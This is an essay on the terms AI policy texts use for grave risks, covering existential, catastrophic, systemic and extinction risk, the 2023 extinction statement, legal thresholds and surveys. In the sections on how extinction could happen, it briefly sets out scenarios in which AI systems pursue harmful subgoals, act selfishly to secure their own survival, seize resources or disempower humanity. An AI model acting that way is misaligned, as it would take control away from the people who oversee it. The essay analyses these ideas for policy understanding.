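# The words AI policy texts use for the size of a risk: existential, catastrophic, severe and systemic

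## What do the words for large risks mean, and where do they come from?

Since 2023, researchers, governments, legislatures and AI companies have published many texts about the gravest harms that artificial intelligence might cause, but they use different words for them. Some refer to "extinction", others to "catastrophic", "severe" or "extreme" harm, and European lawmakers chose "systemic risk". The choice of word affects how much a person can say in public without seeming alarmist. In a statute, it can also determine which companies have duties and when a regulator may intervene. Most of these words are older than AI policy. Philosophers, disaster planners and bank supervisors developed them for other problems, and the words still carry those earlier meanings.

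### Probability, severity and spread

In ordinary speech a risk is anything that might go wrong, but specialists use the word more exactly. The OECD's *Emerging Risks in the 21st Century* (2003), a study from an organisation of mostly wealthy states, defines risk as a combination of the probability that a harmful event will occur and the damage it would do. Many analysts multiply the two, as Seth Baum does in *Review of: Global Catastrophic Risks* (2009). On that formula, a one-in-a-thousand chance of ten million deaths counts as the same size of risk as the certain loss of ten thousand lives.

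The words for large risks mostly describe how much damage would be done, not how likely it is. Baum notes that global catastrophic risks are those of the highest magnitude, whatever their probability, and "severe" and "existential" also describe only magnitude. Someone who calls a risk catastrophic may still think it very unlikely.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided damage into scope (the size of the group at risk) and intensity (how badly each member of the group fares). Scope can be personal, local or global. Intensity is "endurable" if the victims can recover or find ways to cope, and "terminal" if they cannot. A stolen car is personal and endurable, while a death is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. Thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Bostrom called the sixth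 combination, global and terminal, existential risk.

The grid leaves out how harm spreads, for example from one bank to the next. With that added, a risk word can convey four things, though no word in common use conveys all four: how many people the harm reaches, whether they can recover, how it spreads, and how likely it is.

### Existential risk and global catastrophe

Bostrom defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The word "permanently" excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom therefore classes a world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style regime that lasted a decade, as endurable. A nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan would not be an existential risk either, though it might be terminal for the target cities.

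The definition also covers outcomes that people survive. Bostrom sorts existential disasters into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers", and only the bangs are sudden extinctions. In a crunch, human life continues but its further development is permanently blocked. The list included AI from the start. In one of the bangs, a superintelligent machine with badly chosen goals is given a mathematical problem and turns the whole solar system into a calculating device to solve it.

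Bostrom uses "probability" to mean the best estimate people can make at the time. Some of the scientists behind the first atomic bomb worried that the test might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still classes the test as an existential risk because nobody could be sure beforehand. In this usage, a person can be right to warn of an existential risk from a technology that later proves harmless.

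The philosopher Toby Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential" and an existential risk as one that threatens such destruction. His definition, which Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* reproduces, is shorter than Bostrom's. It does not need to mention extinction, because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Ord distinguishes three forms of existential catastrophe: extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation survives but has little or no value. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, compares Ord's definition with a 2013 restatement of Bostrom's and finds the two essentially equivalent.

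"Extinction" is therefore a narrower term than "existential catastrophe", and Greaves gives examples of existential catastrophes in which humanity does not die out early. A nuclear war or pandemic might leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime might use advanced technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support without bringing extinction closer.

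The wider word has a cost, which is that "potential" is hard to pin down. Suppose a world dictatorship takes hold and has a 1 per cent chance of falling. The best possible future remains open, so on one reading humanity has lost no potential at all. Greaves would still count the takeover as an existential catastrophe, and so prefers to work with expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. Write V for the value of humanity's future, C for the event in question and X for immediate, painless extinction. Then C is an existential catastrophe if

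E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

where E_C(V) is the expected value on the supposition that C happens, E_X(V) is the same for X, and α is a large fraction. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for α but would accept 50. Put plainly, the event must cost a large share of what extinction would cost.

This is clear enough as philosophy, but it would be unworkable as a legal test because a judge would need a figure for the value of the entire future. Extinction is simpler, because people can agree on what it is even if they disagree about how bad it would be, as Greaves notes some philosophers do.

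Disasters that humanity may survive are further down the scale. Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković edited a book of essays on them in 2008. *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a web page about the book from the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, gives two reference points. An event with 10,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage, such as a major earthquake, is too small to be a global catastrophe. An event with 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in losses, such as an influenza pandemic, is large enough, even if some region escapes it. The page deliberately leaves events between these points unclassified. Baum's review treats the upper point as a threshold of "roughly" 10 million deaths or $10 trillion, which is more definite than the page's wording.

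Real disasters fall into that gap, and not always by both measures. The OECD study records that Tropical Cyclone Gorky killed 138,000 people in Bangladesh in 1991. Hurricane Andrew, a year later, killed only 38 people, but its cost of close to $30 billion puts it above the lower reference point. It therefore matters a great deal whether a definition requires both figures or just one. California's AI law of 2025, SB 53, requires just one. Its "catastrophic risk" starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Those thresholds are far below the earthquake that Bostrom and Ćirković considered too small to qualify.

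Counting by event also misses some large harms. The OECD's figures show that infectious diseases killed about 13 million people a year around 2000. That is more than the upper reference point, but the deaths did not come from a single event. The study acknowledges that the notion of a disaster leaves out harms spread thinly over time and place, and gives asbestos as an example.

### "Systemic": from banks to online platforms

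*Things are different today* (Renn, Lucas and colleagues, 2017) traces the idea of systemic risk to debates about global finance in the 1970s, after the collapse of the post-war Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates. Bank supervisors had long overseen banks one at a time, using deposit insurance and minimum capital requirements. The newer worry was contagion, in which one bank's failure drags down others until the whole financial system stops working. The economists George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott gave the definition that later writers quote most, the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts or components". Renn and colleagues object that this definition is far too broad. It works only once someone has said which system is at stake, because a single firm is also a system, and so is a match, which "breaks down" as a whole when somebody lights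 it.

The OECD study took the term from finance but leaves financial markets aside. It defines a systemic risk as one that affects "the systems on which society depends", such as health, transport, the environment and telecommunications. This definition no longer requires contagion and depends instead on the importance of what fails. Renn and colleagues ask how large the impact must be, how large a group must be to count as a society, and how heavily it must depend on the system. They find no answers in the OECD's text and doubt that anyone could supply them.

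The term "systemic risk" entered EU law after the 2008 financial crisis. *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) created the European Systemic Risk Board, which oversees the financial system as a whole. The regulation's current text defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption in the financial system that could have "serious negative consequences for the real economy" and for the internal market. The preamble gives three main criteria for judging whether an institution matters to the system: its size, whether others could take over its services, and how closely it is connected to the rest. A medium-sized bank can therefore matter more than a larger one if other institutions depend on it more.

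Twelve years later the phrase reappeared in the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), which obliges very large online platforms and search engines to "identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks in the Union" that stem from the design, functioning or use of their services. "Very large" means at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, or 10 per cent of its population, according to the European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026). Samuel Carey points out in *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025) that the Act does not define systemic risk. It instead lists concerns, which *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* summarises as illegal content, fundamental rights, public security and elections, and public health, including the wellbeing of minors.

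Amazon went to court to challenge the European Commission's decision to treat its store as a very large platform. It argued that online marketplaces could not cause systemic risk because they do not depend on one another as banks do, and so do not form a system. The EU's General Court rejected this argument on 19 November 2025. Andrea Palumbo explains in *What makes a risk "systemic"?* that the judges took the term to cover risks to society as a whole that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, whether or not the companies are interconnected.

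Palumbo welcomes the judgment as a break with financial law. Catalin Gabriel Stanescu (2026), in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act*, thinks calling it a break goes too far, since the Act still singles out companies by their scale and requires them to act before harm occurs, much as bank supervision does. Palumbo also infers that the list of concerns is complete, while Stanescu observes that the court never ruled on the point. Stanescu's reading seems safer. Both agree that under this Act a risk can be systemic without any contagion between companies, if its reach is wide enough.

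### One scale, and a word that does not fit on it

Most of the terms so far have a place on a scale of how many people a harm affects.

| Term | People affected | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risk in SB 53 | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage | Not part of the definition |
| Global catastrophic risk | 10,000 deaths are too few, 10 million are enough | Possible |
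| Extinction risk | Everyone | None |
| Existential risk | Humanity as a whole and its future, though not always through death | None |

"Serious", "severe" and "extreme" can go almost anywhere on this scale, depending on whether an author attaches a number. "Systemic" belongs on a different scale, which describes how far a harm could spread. A banking collapse that freezes payments across a country may kill nobody and still be systemic in financial law, while a burst dam that drowns thousands in one valley need not be. The 45 million people in the Digital Services Act are users, not victims, so that figure also measures potential spread. "Systemic" and "catastrophic" can't be ranked against each other any more than "contagious" and "fatal" can, but a risk can be both, as a severe pandemic is. The EU's AI Act of 2024 has its own definition of systemic risk, tied to the most capable general-purpose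 AI models, but there too the word does not mark a level between "severe" and "catastrophic".

### Whom a text binds, and what a definition does

The force of a word depends heavily on the kind of text it appears in. An open statement binds nobody, and its signatories risk only their reputations. An intergovernmental declaration commits the governments that endorse it, but usually only politically, and it places no duty on companies. A statute binds everyone it covers, and regulators or courts enforce it.

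Codes of practice fall somewhere in between. A company chooses whether to sign one, but the code may rest on a statute that the company must obey anyway. Under the AI Act, following the code is one way for a company to show that it meets its legal duties. Carey calls this arrangement co-regulation, in which legislators set broad requirements and leave much of the detail to industry and expert bodies. A company's own policy binds mainly its staff, and management can rewrite it unless a law requires the company to publish and follow it.

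The European Systemic Risk Board's recommendations are not binding, but recipients must act on them or justify their inaction.

When a term does have legal consequences, lawyers may call it legally actionable. A defined term can do five main jobs:

- It can decide who is covered. Under the Digital Services Act the number of users does this alone. Palumbo notes that the Commission need not prove that a particular platform actually causes systemic risks.
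- It can fix a duty. Very large platforms must assess systemic risks at least once a year, and Stanescu lists further burdens, among them independent audits, access to data for researchers and supervisory fees.
- It can trigger a report, so that a company must notify an authority when an event meets the definition.
- It can protect a whistleblower. If the law shields employees who disclose a danger of the defined kind, an employee who is worried about some other danger has to rely on more general rules.
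- It can permit a stop order, by which a regulator or court blocks a product because the defined risk is present.

These jobs need different amounts of precision. The Digital Services Act can leave "systemic risk" undefined because a user count determines which companies are covered, and the phrase only has to describe what those companies must look for. A stop order needs more precise wording because the company will dispute that the risk exists, and a judge will need a standard exact enough to test against the evidence.

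## Why did the 2023 statement say "extinction", and what did the word achieve?

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence open statement: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." The signatories included the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement bound nobody, so any effect it had must have come from its wording and its signatories.

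### Breaking a taboo

The idea came from David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, who later described its background to a committee of Canada's parliament. In 2012 an online course on deep learning, the method behind today's AI, convinced him that superintelligent machines might arrive within a few decades. He entered the field hoping that the experts had good reasons not to worry about human extinction, but found that hardly anyone had thought about it. For most of his career, he said, the subject was "taboo", and researchers feared that raising it would hurt their careers. Outside the field, Krueger (2023) recalled in *Facing ai extinction*, the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, could not suppress her laughter when asked whether it was "crazy" to worry that AI would kill everyone on Earth.

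In the preamble to the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, the organisers wrote that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks. They wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took those risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everybody knows it and knows that everybody else does. Without it, researchers who worry in private may keep quiet because they don't know that their colleagues worry too. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, thought this had happened in AI. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, quotes him calling the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their concerns only in private.

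Collecting the signatures posed the same problem on a smaller scale, because many people would sign only if others they respected had already signed. In a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, Hendrycks described working out who would sign without any friends on the list, who would need two or three, and who would need seven. He approached them in that order over about a month. He thinks a single email to everybody at once "would have completely failed".

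More than 350 people had signed the statement when it was published. At the top of the list were Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had shared a Turing Award, a leading prize in computing, with Yann LeCun of Meta for their work on neural networks. Neither LeCun nor Meta's leaders signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) drew attention to the signatories who were professors from Chinese universities or specialists in pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology.

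In these remarks Hendrycks and Krueger do not compare "extinction" with "existential" or "catastrophic", but their aims suggest why they preferred "extinction". If the taboo was on talk of extinction, a statement about catastrophic risk would have left it in place. "Existential" has a technical meaning that includes disasters people survive, and most readers would have needed it explained. People close to the project did use "existential" among themselves, though the public statement used the narrower and plainer word. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on a forum for the effective altruism movement, where many people work on these risks, expressed the hope of bringing "AI x-risk" (existential risk) further into the "overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without being dismissed.

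### An extinction risk among survivable ones

Hendrycks had different reasons for comparing AI to pandemics and to nuclear war. He said in the press release that few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19, and he wanted institutions in place before AI also took the world by surprise. He cited nuclear war as a danger that countries had reduced by cooperating.

The sentence does not mention climate change, although climate scientists signed it. Commenters under the forum announcement approved of the omission on tactical grounds. One expected that a comparison with climate change would draw attacks from the American left for seeming to belittle climate change, and from the right for making AI risk look just as political. Another argued that governments neglect pandemics and nuclear weapons, so a promise to treat AI like them is not very reassuring. The environmentalist Bill McKibben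 signed despite the omission. He told a reporter that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one of these problems in time.

The comparisons also made the sentence ambiguous. Most pandemics and many nuclear wars would leave survivors, so the wording groups a risk of extinction with risks that mostly fall short of it. The computer security writer Bruce Schneier explains in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he signed without believing that AI could cause human extinction. He had read the sentence as putting three dangers "in the same bucket", and he thought that spending as much effort on AI risk as on future pandemics was "a really low bar". The headlines about extinction surprised him, and he admitted that he should have paid attention to that word.

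A signature therefore does not prove that the signatory thinks extinction is possible, let alone likely. The statement also gives no probability, so people could sign in good faith whether they expected extinction or thought it very unlikely. Measured by expected deaths, even a 1-in-800 chance of killing all 8 billion people is as large a risk as the certain death of 10 million.

### A priority without a measure

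Two months earlier, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, another non-profit, had urged AI labs to pause for six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time (Goudarzi, 2023). More than 1,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but few of them worked at the leading labs. Altman complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, remarks that the 22-word statement hardly has more nuance, but that it does not call for a pause.

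Any specific measure gives potential signatories something to disagree with. Someone may fear AI greatly and still think a six-month pause is too short or impossible to enforce. Hendrycks wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the dangers and the remedies, and he told Roose that a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. The company heads also had less to lose by signing the May statement, which required nothing specific of them, than by supporting a pause that would have interrupted their work.

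The statement's drawback was that it committed its signatories to nothing. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) pointed out that it did not specify what the risks were, how to reduce them or who should do it. Meyer suspected that this was much of the attraction for the companies, since the warning advertised the power of their technology and left them free to decide later what to do. Hendrycks said only that he hoped it would inspire "additional thought on policies".

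Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), a philosopher and two computer scientists, challenged the signatories' use of the word in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should have shut down their data centres at once and handed everything over to governments. Lazar and his co-authors concluded that most signatories must think such systems are a long way off, and that more urgent harms should therefore come first.

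This argument is too quick, because a danger ten years away is urgent if the defences take ten years to build, which was Hendrycks's point about pandemics. It is still awkward for the chief executives, who were building the systems they warned about. Its premise that the danger is distant has also weakened with time. Krueger (2026), in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, expects AI to surpass human intelligence across the board in roughly five years.

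### How would it happen?

Other critics wanted to know how AI could kill everyone. A week after the statement, the online teaching company deeplearning.ai published *Existential Risk?*, a letter whose writer respects some of the signatories but does not see how AI could cause extinction, and asks for a conversation about realistic risks.

Bova reports that Hendrycks, in an email to a news outlet, listed some pathways to "societal-scale risks", a much wider class than extinction. They included AI-made bioweapons deadlier than natural pandemics, dangerous misinformation on a global scale, and a growing dependence on AI that would make it hard to simply shut it down. A bioweapon might conceivably kill everyone, but it is hard to see how misinformation alone could.

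Bengio had said more about the mechanism in comments that the centre circulated before the statement. DW's summary of them gives four ways in which the goals of AI systems that act in the real world could come to clash with human interests, but it doesn't explain how a powerful system would defeat people. A malicious person might give the system harmful instructions, or a well-meaning one might specify a goal badly. A system with a harmless goal might adopt a subgoal that helps to achieve it but does too much harm. Over a longer period, something like evolution might favour AI systems that behave selfishly to secure their own survival.

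Krueger has since told the Canadian committee that developers can instil values in an AI only approximately, and that a small error might lead a superintelligent system to use the resources people need to survive for its own goals. He also describes a slower route, in which no AI turns against people. AI replaces people at work, and they hand political decisions to systems that act too quickly for them to take part, until humanity has no power left to protect itself.

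The three men do not describe the same scenario. Critics can fairly take that as a sign of how speculative the subject was in 2023. It also explains why the organisers kept the statement to one sentence, since each route to extinction they added would probably have lost them some signatures.

### The word in official speeches

The statement appeared on the day that American and European officials met in Sweden to discuss technology policy, and politicians responded quickly. The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, shared it online and wrote that his government was "looking very carefully at this". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* contrasted the earlier laughter at the White House with a new federal research plan, which called for work on the "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at a wide range of tasks). The statement cannot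 have caused that change, because Lazar and his co-authors, writing on the day it came out, already mentioned a White House strategy document and a reference to extinction risk by the prime minister's office. Officials had already begun to take the subject seriously, and the statement gave them a text to quote.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, paraphrased the 2023 statement at a briefing about information on digital platforms. Massoud (2023), in *UN chief warns AI threat on par with 'nuclear war'*, dates his remarks to 12 June. According to Guterres, in *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, the experts had declared AI "an existential threat to humanity on a par with the risk of nuclear war". The signatories had asked for a risk to receive priority, but Guterres reported them as calling AI itself a threat.

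Ursula von der Leyen (2023), president of the European Commission, read the whole sentence to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* on 13 September. She followed it with proposals that were not specific to extinction. She called for quick adoption of the AI Act, which was still under negotiation, and for a global panel of experts modelled on the one for climate change. She also offered AI start-ups time on European supercomputers.

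Sunak (2023) quoted the sentence in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, given at the Royal Society in London on 26 October. But he placed the loss of control over AI among "the most unlikely but extreme cases", told listeners not to lose sleep over it and noted that some experts thought it would never happen. He still argued that leaders had to act when the developers themselves gave such warnings. His answer was to set up an AI Safety Institute, a government body that would test new models, and "not to rush to regulate". At the Bletchley summit a week later, governments agreed on the milder phrase "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

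All three leaders attributed the warning to experts. This let them talk about human extinction on a formal occasion without vouching for the warning themselves, which would have been much harder before hundreds of scientists had signed it. The warning helped to justify a new public institution in Britain, but it did not give any company a new legal duty.

### From a shared sentence to personal warnings

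In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence that combined the word "extinction" with a specific demand. Its signatories called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental tasks, to last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. "Extinction" appeared only in the preamble, at the end of a list of concerns that began with people becoming economically obsolete. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did people as far apart as Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei did not. As in March 2023, a specific demand deterred the people it would have restricted. Krueger has moved in the same direction as the institute, and by January 2026 he was calling for an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

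In September 2026 the warnings came from company staff. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and accused leading labs of "gambling with our lives". His post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there (making AI systems act as people intend), publicly backed him. Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control.

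Such estimates were not new; Hinton had already given one of 10 to 20 per cent. Researchers often use these numbers to express deep uncertainty, but many people outside the labs took them as a safety warning serious enough to ground an aircraft. Some thought Hubinger had blundered, and others suspected marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for senators.

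The estimates measured different outcomes, but people compared them as if they were the same, often under the label "p(doom)", the probability of doom. Hubinger's figure was for extinction. Amodei's 25 per cent was the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include disasters that humanity survives. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined its board, expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence unless alignment improved. He wrote that "most people could die" as a result. By Bostrom's and Ord's definitions, this would be an existential catastrophe, but not necessarily extinction.

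Still, what an insider could say had changed a lot. In 2023, company leaders signed a joint one-sentence statement that contained no number. Three years later, a senior researcher at one of those companies gave his own estimate of the risk from the technology his employer was building.

### Why the word makes a poor legal trigger

American law defined existential risk before the 2023 statement. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which Congress passed as part of its annual defence bill, defines it as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. This is narrower than the philosophers' meaning because it covers only extinction.

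The Act imposes duties only on the government, not on AI companies, and no official can use it to stop a model. The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency must assess global catastrophic and existential threats, including those from emerging technologies, and report to Congress every ten years. They must also prepare a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe and test it in an exercise. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, produced the first assessment, which included AI, in 2024.

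A legal duty to study extinction makes sense, but the word is badly suited to most other legal purposes. Many legal rules apply after something has gone wrong, when a company must report an incident, pay a fine or compensate the victims. After an extinction, nobody would be left to file the report or bring the claim. The prospect of paying damages would also do little to deter a company beforehand, because it can't lose more than it owns, whether its product kills a million people or everyone.

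A legislature could instead let a regulator step in early and stop a model that poses a risk of extinction. The regulator would then have to prove the risk in court, with no past cases from which to calculate its frequency. The company could call experts who think AI will never cause extinction. Its lawyers could also cite Schneier, who signed the statement.

Lawmakers can cover much of the same danger with a lower threshold. A test of more than 50 deaths, like the one in SB 53, would include an event that kills everyone. It also applies to disasters that leave people to investigate and courts to impose penalties. But SB 53 counts only the kinds of incident it lists, so its drafters had to specify how a disaster could happen, which the 2023 signatories did not have to do.

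## Do the words change how people judge AI risk?

"Extinction" makes a poor legal trigger, but the word might still change what people worry about. Many critics of the 2023 statement thought talk of human extinction would draw attention away from harm that AI was already doing. Researchers have since tested part of that objection in experiments. Surveys of experts and of the public also show how much people's answers depend on the wording of the question.

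### The distraction objection

The objection predates the statement. The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, connect it to a 2016 article by Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo, who feared that misguided worries about AI would send resources to the wrong problems. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, a humanities scholar suggests that this might happen because stories about superintelligent machines are vivid and easy to tell, but that doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

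In June 2023, a few weeks after the statement, the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar* quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, critics of the AI industry, made a similar case in *Scientific American*. In Hoes and Gilardi's summary, speculation about future systems diverts attention from harms that AI has already caused and suits technology companies. On this view, a company that warns about a future superintelligence faces less scrutiny over the product it sells today.

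The objection combines two claims that need different evidence. The first is that people who read about extinction will worry less about biased software, deepfake pornography or lost jobs. The second is that newspapers, funders and regulators have limited time and money, so what they spend on extinction they cannot spend on anything else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues for a version of the second claim, in which influential policy agendas leave a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

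The usual reply to critics is that people can worry about both extinction and the harms the critics raise. The 2023 statement called for making extinction risk from AI a priority "alongside" other risks, but the examples it gave did not include those harms.

### Three experiments with headlines

In 2024, Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim about individuals on 10,800 people from an online survey platform. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about existential threats from AI, a second read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the *New York Times*. Across the three experiments,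 participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of harm, how likely the harm was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

The existential headlines modestly raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. These increases are about 7 and 6 per cent of the scale's range.

Among readers of the existential headlines, ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. If the headlines had distracted readers from immediate harms, these ratings should have fallen. In the second experiment, readers of the existential headlines did rate the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale,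 as the critics would predict, but the difference just missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, they rated the impact 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could easily explain. Hoes and Gilardi write in the article that they found no consistent evidence of distraction, which their results support better than the stronger claim in their title.

The experiments have two weaknesses as a test of the objection. First, participants rated each harm separately, so they could rate every harm highly, whereas distraction is a problem only when attention is scarce. The first two experiments also asked people to rank the risks, which forces a choice, but the article bases its conclusion on the ratings. Second, the experiments measured the effect of a few headlines, not of months of news coverage. Hoes was suitably careful in a University of Zurich announcement,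 saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

Some campaigners have the opposite complaint, that talk of extinction moves people too little. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that such talk has not produced lasting public pressure because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and see no link to their own lives. They report that concern rises more when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, and they tested such messages on 1,063 people. Several work for advocacy groups that want the public to mobilise, so they have an interest in finding a message that works. Their complaint is hard to reconcile with the fear that extinction crowds out everything else.

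None of these experiments isolates the effect of a single word. The headlines were about different subjects, so comparing them can't show whether "extinction" affects readers differently from "catastrophe".

### How the question moves the experts' answers

The best-known expert figure for AI risk is a median of 5 per cent. It comes from a series of surveys that Katja Grace leads at the research group AI Impacts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, which had 2,778 respondents who had published at leading AI venues. Each respondent received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Nearly all of them also received a fourth question, about the long-run effects of machines that outperform people at every task. They answered it by dividing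 100 per cent among outcomes that ranged from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| What the question asked about | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from future AI advances | 5% | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, from human inability to control advanced AI | 10% | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from future AI advances within 100 years | Not asked | 5% | 14.4% |
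| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome | 5% | 5% | 9% |

The second row should not be higher than the first. Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction by any route. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the same gap had appeared in 2022. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine. The medians exaggerate the effect because people favour round numbers such as 5 and 10. The means for 2023 are only about three points apart.

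All four questions ask about extinction together with other outcomes. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace says she chose the broader wording to include scenarios that effectively end humanity even if some people survive. She acknowledges that nobody can tell how much of the 5 per cent is for literal extinction, and that some respondents' written comments suggest the share is low. The questions therefore measure something close to existential risk in Bostrom's and Ord's sense. Reports that half of AI researchers see at least a 5 per cent chance of extinction make a narrower claim than respondents did.

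The format of the answer can matter far more than the wording. In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which both AI Impacts texts discuss, some college graduates first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then estimated existential risk from AI as "1 in" some number. Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way. Grace replies that researchers have observed this effect only once, and that somebody who means 0.0001 per cent would round it to 0 or 1, not to 5. That is a fair defence of the median, but the result is still a reason not to treat any of these percentages as a measurement.

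Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, refused to take part in the survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many of its questions took an "AI-doomer" perspective. Grace answers that the invitation did not mention risk, and that half the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation before any question mentioned extinction. Respondents who had hardly thought about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent.

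In a newer survey, conducted in mid-2024, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers to write down the one thing that most worried them about AI, without suggesting any answers (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). Only 3 per cent named existential risk, against 11 per cent for malicious use and 9 per cent for misinformation. O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the field of AI safety. It doesn't contradict the AI Impacts result, though, because a person can put the chance of disaster at 5 per cent and still worry more about something they consider certain. The figure also depends on how the answers were sorted. Worries about alignment and control (4 per cent) and about disempowerment (1 per cent) were counted separately, and the three together would come to about 8 per cent at most.

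Who is asked can affect the answers more than the wording does. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on a Harvard audience that had chosen to attend an event on the subject. Before it began, their median answer to a slightly altered version of the first AI Impacts question was around 50 per cent. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that concern also varied among experts, and that those who knew least about AI safety research were the least concerned. This may be because knowing more about the research makes people more concerned, or only because concerned people read more about it.

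### What the polls can and cannot tell us

Pollsters rarely repeat one another's questions, so most comparisons between public polls are unreliable. YouGov provides one of the few useful baselines. In April 2023 it asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46 per cent were very or somewhat concerned. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has since risen from 42 to 61 per cent among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45 to 44 per cent. If the wording affected the public at all, it did not affect everyone equally.

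YouGov has also asked almost the same question about "a technology" instead of AI, and 41 per cent were concerned, a smaller share than for AI. AI is a technology, so concern about the wider category should be at least as high. The surveys took place at different times, so this is weak evidence, but it fits the expert survey, where the more specific cause also got the higher number.

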